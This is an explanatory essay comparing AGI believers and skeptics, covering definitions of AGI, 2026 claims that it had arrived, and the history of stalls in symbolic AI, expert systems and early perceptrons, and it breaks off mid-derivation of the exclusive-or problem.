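# Believers and Skeptics on AGI: Past Stalls in AI and What They Imply for Forecasts

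## What believers and skeptics disagree about, and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across the range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers have pursued this goal since the 1950s, and more than once the leading approach stopped delivering what its proponents had promised. The current approach is based on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Believers expect these methods to reach AGI within roughly a decade with only ordinary improvements. Skeptics expect the methods to fall short, or AGI to take much longer, and cite the earlier disappointments as a reason. Believers reply that those setbacks had causes that no longer apply, or that researchers soon overcame them.

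### How a language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage is called pre-training. Some grasp of physics or law helps in predicting the next line of a physics solution or a court ruling, which is how a system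 trained to predict words becomes able to answer questions.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so companies train it further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies the main steps of recent years. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that making language models larger works. Training on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model shifts towards those they prefer, made ChatGPT possible. Reasoning models came next. Developers train them by trial and reward to work through steps before answering, and they do better at coding, mathematics and science.

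Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of text, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. Scaling means increasing model size, data and compute to get a better model. Since 2020, researchers have had fitted formulas, called scaling laws, for how far this reduces prediction error. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, in its biggest run to date, using more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

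### Two camps and three claims

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the people in this debate into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt that it can or will. Both camps have a strong and a weak wing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, considers this change inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak one, considers it likely if present trends hold and superhuman machines are feasible at all. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden think that such forecasts mean little.

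A transformationalist need not be a believer. Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2014 that human-level machines would probably arrive by mid-century, well over a decade later. The word "skeptic" is even more ambiguous, since people use it for anyone who holds one of three claims: that current methods will stop improving, that AGI is far off, or that AI will change the economy slowly. Someone can hold any one of these and reject the others.

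The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of the view that current methods are reaching their limits. In an October 2025 lecture described by R&D World, he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He said that both are observed regularities and that Moore's law ended. He cited two disappointing releases, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as evidence that the same was happening to LLMs. He is right that a fitted trend is not guaranteed to continue. But two disappointing releases are weak evidence that one has ended, and even if LLMs stopped improving, AGI might still arrive early by another route. Marcus favours hybrid systems with different parts for different jobs, although he doubts that AGI is close and wonders whether it is the right goal.

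It is just as consistent to expect steady improvement and a late AGI. The philosopher Dan Williams defends a position close to this, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). His responsible skeptics, among whom he counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, accept what today's systems can do and do not confidently predict that progress will stall. Williams doubts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that the resulting feedback will quickly produce systems far beyond the ablest humans, and that the world will then change at unprecedented speed. Responsible skeptics expect slower feedback, more uneven abilities and more gradual social change, so they dispute the speed and scale of change but accept its direction. Williams also admits that none of the skeptical arguments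 he knows is decisive, so a responsible skeptic has to plan for being wrong.

Believers in AGI can still expect the economy to change slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that when GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had thought it would overturn the software business at once, but people kept buying from the same firms and working with the same tools. According to *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a digest of the interview by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he blamed the economy's inertia, not the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that such arguments blur. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. Firms then build it into widely used products, and later it affects productivity or employment. A computer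 scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months and factories don't need rewiring to use software.

In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that people keep these claims apart in practice. He argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do, and that most economists consider, at best, only the systems that already exist. If he is right, many forecasts of slow economic change are really forecasts that AI will be weak. One could test this by asking forecasters to assume that AI can do nearly any task and seeing whether their forecasts change.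 Altman's forecast would not need to change, because it rests on habit. Neither would the forecasts of some people whom Amadori and colleagues group under a "replacement doctrine". These people expect machines to take over nearly all human work but still foresee a recognisable economy, with humans as owners and consumers.

### Four things called a wall

Skeptics often say that AI will "hit a wall". A respectable version of this argument relies on the S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. Theodore Modis, who has spent his career fitting such curves, argues that anything that grows under competition eventually follows one, and that Kurzweil mistakes the steep middle for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that each technology does flatten, but a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. The early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to where it will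 level off. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. The shape of a curve also doesn't show why growth flattens, and there are at least four possible causes.

In the 1980s, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued that AI faces a limit in principle, one that no effort or money can overcome. In Fisher and Severini's account, they held that intelligence comes only from biological evolution, which would rule out artificial intelligence. But Searle's argument was about understanding, and most definitions of AGI require only that a machine can do the work, even if it understands nothing in his sense. The economist Daron Acemoglu proposed a narrower limit in 2024. He argued that where there is no good information on what counts as success, AI will learn from what humans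 do, and so will not outdo them. Mathematics does have a clear standard of success, a valid proof. Williams recounts that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859. Management and design have no such standard, so Acemoglu's limit might still hold there.

When an input runs short, the method would still work if it had more of that input. The usual worry is text, though chips and electricity can run short too. People write only so much, and filling the gap with model-written text risks what researchers call model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the last one's output and gets worse. A shortage can end when someone finds more of the input, a substitute, or a way to manage with less.

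Progress can also stall because costs grow too fast. In that case the necessary input is available and would help, but each gain costs more than the last, until nobody will pay. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimates that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, steady progress takes twice the effort after 13 years and eight times the effort after 39. The price of GPT-6 Astra may show something similar, although what a company charges is not what it spends. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives the price as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, up from $4 and $20 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But costs can grow too fast in one kind of work while falling in another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 75% more per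 task than Sol on general evaluations, with the same overall score of 61. On software engineering, Astra needed only about a third as many tokens as Sol, which more than offset its higher price.

Sometimes the fault is in the measurement. Scores cannot pass 100%, so a test that the best models have mastered cannot show further improvement. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often reach this point within two years. Scores can also be too high because test questions leaked into a model's training text. Even the set-up of a test can change the score considerably, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the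 standard version, which wipes that reasoning after every move. Someone could report a stall from the lower score alone, or a solved problem from the higher one.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this definition into breadth, meaning the system is good at many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning it works without a person directing every step. The charter doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Much paid work is physical, so whether a system qualifies can depend on whether physical work is included.

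Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey required only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human, and writers sometimes quote that wording when reporting the newer results. A companion question covers full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

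High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour ought to have nearly the same forecast date, since machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI authors in 2023, the median respondent gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in one place to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and in another to how the questions were framed. Framing is the better explanation, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Perhaps a whole job sounds harder than the tasks that make it up. A believer can accurately cite 2047 and a skeptic 2116 from the same survey.

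In 2024, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The levels compare a system with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system is as good as the top tenth, and a "virtuoso" system is as good as the top hundredth. The highest level is "superhuman". A separate scale for autonomy runs from a tool that a person uses to an agent that acts alone. "Competent" is probably closest to what most people mean by AGI.

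In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a well-tested theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. They then adapted the tests that psychologists give to people and counted each ability as a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Scores varied widely between abilities, with some of the worst gaps in long-term memory.

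### Has AGI arrived?

Several prominent people said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, each by a different measure. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an interview covered by TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, said it arrived in the first months of the year, when he thought the leading models became as smart as a person. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also declared AGI achieved that spring. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that makes a billion-dollar app which is popular for a while and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

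The claims grew bolder with GPT-6 Astra. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra was it. In the spring he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman seems to agree. Days before the launch, he reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Huang was less guarded, announcing that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen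 Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*.

Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He published his own ten-point definition, and Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* reports his judgment that Astra meets one or two of the points. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that Huang's post also promoted Nvidia's chips, of which he wanted another 400,000 running, and that he had recently dismissed the term as meaningless. Huang's commercial interest does not make his claim false, but nobody can check the claim without a definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but explicitly said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

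Astra can at least be compared with existing definitions of AGI. Of the criteria in the charter's definition, it has made the most progress on autonomy. In a test of operating a computer, it completed 72.6% of the tasks and took about 40 minutes on each, while Sol completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating business workflows with many steps. None of these figures compares Astra with human workers, so they can't establish whether it meets the definition, but a system that fails at more than half of such workflows is hard to describe as outperforming people at most valuable work. Artificial Analysis also ranked Astra below Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Brockman's belief is easier to defend if the definition covers only the kinds of computer work that Astra does well.

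HLMI is simpler to judge. A system does not qualify if people still do even one task better or more cheaply, and Astra falls short because it cannot mend a pipe. It falls short of full automation of labour for the same reason.

DeepMind's levels allow a more generous rating. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, which is far beyond the median skilled adult. It also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. But the office results are weaker, so "competent" is a defensible grade for its work as a whole and "expert" only for parts of it.

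The ten-ability score is the hardest to guess, because Astra's launch results do not correspond to the ten tests. Keeping its reasoning from one move to the next made a great difference to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, but that is memory within a single session. GPT-5 lacked long-term memory, which means retaining what it learns for days or years. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally, so a model with full marks for nine and zero for the tenth would score 90% but still not be AGI.

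## 1956 to 1993: AI built on hand-written rules

The first leading approach to AI was symbolic. Programmers described a problem in symbols, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the terms of a logical formula, and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them. The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Four of its pioneers, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, founded the leading laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. All four preferred symbols to training networks of simulated neurons, such as the perceptron. Their approach stalled in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when programs that could solve puzzles failed on larger problems. It stalled again in the late 1980s, when companies found that large collections of rules cost too much to maintain.

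### Problem-solving by search

Newell and Simon, with the programmer Clifford Shaw, wrote the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in mathematical logic, and then the General Problem Solver. Pamela McCorduck explains in *This Could Be Important* that both used methods that people use. The programs looked for a step that would bring them closer to the goal, worked backwards from the goal to find what must come just before it, and split large goals into smaller ones.

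All of this served to guide a search. A search program starts from one state, such as a chess position, and lists every state that a permitted move can reach. It then repeats this for each of those states until it finds the goal. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so the number of possible positions multiplies by about 35 with each move, counting each player's turn as a move. It reaches about 1.8 billion after six moves and 2.8 quadrillion after ten. A computer that checked a million positions a second would need half an hour to look six moves ahead, 26 days for eight and 87 years for ten. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in the same time.

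This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. More computing always helps, but each extra move takes 35 times as much computing as the one before. Programmers responded with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which moves to examine. A chess program, for example, scored each position by adding up features that strong players consider important. But a heuristic for chess is useless for translating Russian, so each new problem needed new human expertise.

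Mathematicians later found a deeper reason for the difficulty. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that many of AI's central problems turned out to be NP-complete or worse. Nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Programs could still do well on some cases, but researchers could no longer expect one trick to solve every case.

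Researchers also kept the search manageable by limiting programs to small, simplified worlds. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT finished SHRDLU, a program that took instructions in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It could work out what a pronoun referred to, point out an ambiguous question and explain what it had just done. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh reports that Winograd later criticised this work, saying that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even within its world of blocks.

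### What the pioneers predicted

Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes at length from the best-known early forecast. In a 1957 talk written with Newell, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. He also predicted, without the ten-year deadline, that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future".

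The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In a 1998 email, Simon told the computer scientist William Rapaport that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. That assessment is generous, since the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had forecast. Chess proved a poor guide to general intelligence, although several pioneers had thought that building a machine that mastered it would reveal the core of human thought.

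Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many early forecasts to their original sources and concluded that people often exaggerate them. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI.

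This context softens the forecast less than it seems to. Under comparative advantage, the person who does a job need not be the one who does it best. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him because her time is worth more in court. Simon could therefore expect machines to be capable of every job while people kept some of them. That falls short of HLMI, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper at every task, but it is close to AGI. Haigh quotes other equally bold statements by Simon from 1960, including one that machines able to replace people in every function within organisations were "much less than 25 years" away.

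The mathematician I. J. Good made the most explicit forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. He expected an "explosion" of progress once a machine could design a better one. In 1962 he predicted that explosion for 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far beyond any human to about 1994, give or take ten years.

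Minsky wrongly predicted in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". People more often quote a bolder remark from a 1970 article in *Life*, but the 1967 prediction is safer evidence. The *Life* journalist, Brad Darrach, reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's actual view in 1970 is less clear. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take "four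 to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981.

Others were less confident. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected the report's argument to be weak, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level machines, so the famous predictions may come from an unusually optimistic minority.

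### The machine translation review of 1966

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. The US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research, mostly on turning Russian scientific papers into English. In 1964 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee, known as ALPAC. The committee looked at the demand for translation, its cost, and the quality of machine translations.

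In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". The committee cited a study in which people read physics texts 21% more slowly in raw machine output than in human translation, with 29% lower comprehension. Correcting the output by hand helped, but the Air Force's corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 in an average month.

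ALPAC also printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article about space biology. One of them turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The committee noted that a 1954 demonstration, which used simple selected sentences, had produced more readable English than these later systems. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this was unfair because its designers had built the demonstration to handle only a restricted set of sentences. He is right that the comparison does not show that translation programs had become worse, but it does show how little the demonstration revealed about ordinary text. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, had concluded by 1964 that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

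ALPAC did not recommend abandoning research on language. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, as science and not as a route to cheap translation. Hutchins writes that the report still ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Some projects survived, including one at Wayne State University until 1972 and another at the University of Texas until 1975. Others had ended before the report appeared, and Georgetown University's had received no money after 1963. Hutchins also corrects ALPAC's well-known figure of $20 million for past spending, estimating that only $12 million to $13 million went to machine translation research in the United States.

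### The Lighthill report of 1973

Britain's review covered AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked for an outsider's opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

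Lighthill approved of two kinds of work, automating specific practical tasks and using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought progress in both was respectable but disappointing. He mainly criticized the research meant to connect them, including robots that stacked blocks and programs intended to solve any kind of problem. He found that programs succeeded only when their authors built in a lot of human knowledge about a particular subject. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs, and he credited their skill to the people who wrote the scoring rules. He blamed the disappointments above all on the combinatorial explosion.

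Lighthill admired SHRDLU, but noted that a large computer could only just sustain a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider world. Some scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s. He also reported the view of skeptics, who correctly expected no general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

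The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own purpose, to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Historians have since questioned the report's independence. Agar (2020), in *What Is Science For?*, shows that the council steered Lighthill early on. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The combinatorial explosion was still a real problem, but these doubts about the report's independence make the cuts that followed weak evidence of what a neutral panel would have decided.

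According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government ended AI support at all but two universities. Large-scale funding did not return until a 1982 review led to the Alvey programme. In the United States, funding came under pressure because Congress was worried about military influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required defence-funded research to be relevant to military needs, and Haigh describes a 1973 law that explicitly prohibited the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the field's main sponsor, from funding anything else. Some of this pressure would therefore have come even if AI had met its targets.

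### Expert systems

Lighthill had found that programs built on knowledge of a particular subject worked where those relying on general reasoning failed, and many AI researchers were reaching the same conclusion. One of the programs he praised was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum developed it with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Feigenbaum and his students later built more of these "expert systems", including Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections.

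An expert system has two main parts. One is a set of if-then rules that record what a specialist knows, and the other is an inference engine, a general program that applies them. A simple system for checking computer orders might have these three rules:

- If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- If there is no room in the cabinet for a controller, add a second cabinet.
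- If a cabinet has no power supply, add one.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose cabinet is full. The engine compares the order with the rules and adds a controller because the first rule applies. Then the second rule applies, and after that the third. When no more rules apply, the order is complete. The program never has to search through thousands of possible arrangements.

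The most famous expert system did this job on a much larger scale. After engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) tried and failed to write an ordinary program for configuring its VAX computers, the company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who built R1, later called XCON. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that a typical VAX had about 90 components. DEC used the program regularly from January 1980. In *R1* (1980), McDermott explains that the program used its knowledge of the task to build one acceptable configuration, while earlier programs typically generated possibilities and tested each one. The first release had 480 rules.

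By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. Other accounts put them at $40 million. Haigh describes the higher figure as a boast by DEC and attributes it to XCON and a related system together, which may explain the difference. Executives at other companies took notice. The chemical company DuPont soon had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

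Governments also funded AI. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing as it had in television manufacturing. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain and Europe started their own programmes. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. One of their test cases was a self-driving vehicle.

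### Why the expert systems boom ended

The first technical problem was that people had to enter the knowledge rule by rule. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert whenever the system made a mistake. The rules also needed updating as the world changed, and in a system with thousands of rules this was a permanent job. For example, if a manufacturer introduced a disk drive with a built-in controller, the first rule above would add an unnecessary second controller. Someone would then have to write an exception and check that it did not upset other rules.

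By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each per year, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below either estimate of XCON's savings, so the expense was probably worthwhile. Few companies had a task so large and so well defined. Many others had bought software to replace scarce experts, then needed to hire a different kind of scarce expert to maintain it. Relational databases also came out of research laboratories, and start-ups also sold them to large companies, but that business thrived and produced Oracle.

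The second problem was that the systems failed in situations their rules did not anticipate. If a customer wanted a spare disk drive to keep in a cupboard, a program following the three rules above would still add a controller, a cabinet and a power supply. A clerk would see that the customer needs none of these, but the program has no information about what a spare is for. In 1984 McCarthy criticised expert systems for lacking this kind of common sense, according to Scry AI's *The Second AI Winter and Resurgence of AI Between 1980-2010*. Adding more rules fixes only the cases that somebody has foreseen.

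Douglas Lenat tried to supply the missing common sense by hand. His project, Cyc, began in the 1980s with an estimate that recording an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. The system was then supposed to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh writes that it did not achieve Lenat's grand vision, in part because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

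The hardware market collapsed before the software market did. Many AI programmers used a language called Lisp, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. Customers had little reason to buy them once ordinary computers could run the same programs well enough. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse to 1987. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, and in 1988 it cancelled new AI spending under the Strategic Computing Initiative, although its work on speech recognition had gone well. A *Wall Street Journal* headline of July 1990, quoted in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, reported "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry. The Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s, and by about 1993 expert systems were nearing the low point of their decline.

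People in the field had anticipated this. The term "AI winter" dates from a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984, when money was still pouring in. Its moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to escape the stigma. He called this unlikely, but much of it came true within a few years.

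### Were there two AI winters?

In the usual account, AI had a first winter from about 1974 to 1980 and a second that began in the late 1980s. Historians broadly accept the second but disagree about the first. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, acknowledges that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report hurt basic research. But in *Boomtimes* (2013) he calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 a boom, because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

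Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing. It had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. A few elite laboratories did lose funding that had been easy to get, and Haigh calls this a "frost" in an interview covered by TWiT's *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Mostly a Marketing Term*. People from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs, so the whole field came to be remembered as having declined.

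The membership figures are good evidence against a general collapse of interest. They are much weaker evidence about funding, since joining a society costs little, and almost no evidence about whether the methods were working. Haigh himself writes that the early AI researchers "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" what their methods could do. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered explosive growth. Within a few years, he said, the problems looked harder and methods that worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks. The field was growing while its original programme was stalled, and someone who looked only at funding or membership could easily have missed this.

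Muehlhauser concludes that promoters of the 1980s boom were mostly selling narrow commercial tools, not human-level AI. A company that bought software to check orders was not betting on AGI, although Cyc had broader ambitions and the Fifth Generation plan referred to intelligent computers. In one large collection of forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power and owed little to expert systems.

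The record up to 1993 weakens the claim that AGI forecasts have failed repeatedly, because it shows only one clear wave of failed forecasts, made between the late 1950s and about 1970. A few prominent people made most of them, and Good made several because he kept moving his date. The disappointments of the 1980s were mainly commercial, so it is a mistake to count them as another failed prediction of human-level AI. But believers can't count the lack of failed forecasts after about 1973 as a success. Most researchers avoided giving dates because the earlier ones had gone so badly, so there were few forecasts that could fail.

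The stalls themselves give skeptics a stronger argument, one that does not depend on what anyone forecast. In both, researchers built something that worked in a small or carefully chosen setting but could not practically extend it, because of search in one case and the labour of writing rules in the other. In 1982 a writer for *Fortune* called the underlying error the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they can build up from it to an intelligent machine. Anyone who applies the same argument to a later method has to show that it too works only on easy cases, because the combinatorial explosion and the cost of knowledge engineers came from how these particular systems were built.

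## 1957 to 2019: neural networks stall twice and return

While most AI researchers were writing rules by hand, a smaller group built networks of simple units and let training set the strength of the connections between them. This approach stalled in the mid-1960s because nobody knew how to train more than one layer of connections. It recovered in the 1980s, declined again in the 1990s, and became the dominant approach in AI after 2012. Today's language models developed from it, so the reasons it stalled twice are more relevant to the present dispute than the failure of expert systems is.

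### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed the perceptron in 1957. His group later built a room-sized one, the Mark I, with a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Random wiring connected the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which switched on if enough of its sensors were active. These units fed eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Electric motors turned the dials that set the weights.

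An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It switches on if the total reaches a threshold. In training, the machine receives a pattern and a person supplies the correct answer. If the output is right, nothing changes. If a unit stays off when it should be on, the weight of every connection that carried a signal to it rises by a small fixed amount. If it comes on when it should be off, those weights fall by the same amount. In symbols, each weight changes by η(t − o)v, where v is the incoming signal, t the correct output, o the actual output and η the size of the step. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every pattern, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. His theorem doesn't guarantee that such a setting exists.

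The Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's perceptron, presented it to the press in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704, and it correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

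Telling left from right was a very easy case. A perceptron groups patterns by how many sensors they have in common, so it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of the same size that appeared in random places. Rosenblatt was open about this in his technical writing, and he complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

### What a single layer cannot do

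The simplest problem that defeats a single layer of weights is exclusive-or, which should give "on" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs reach an output unit through weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit's threshold is θ. The four cases require:

- neither input on, output off: 0 < θ
- only the first input on, output on: w₁ ≥ θ
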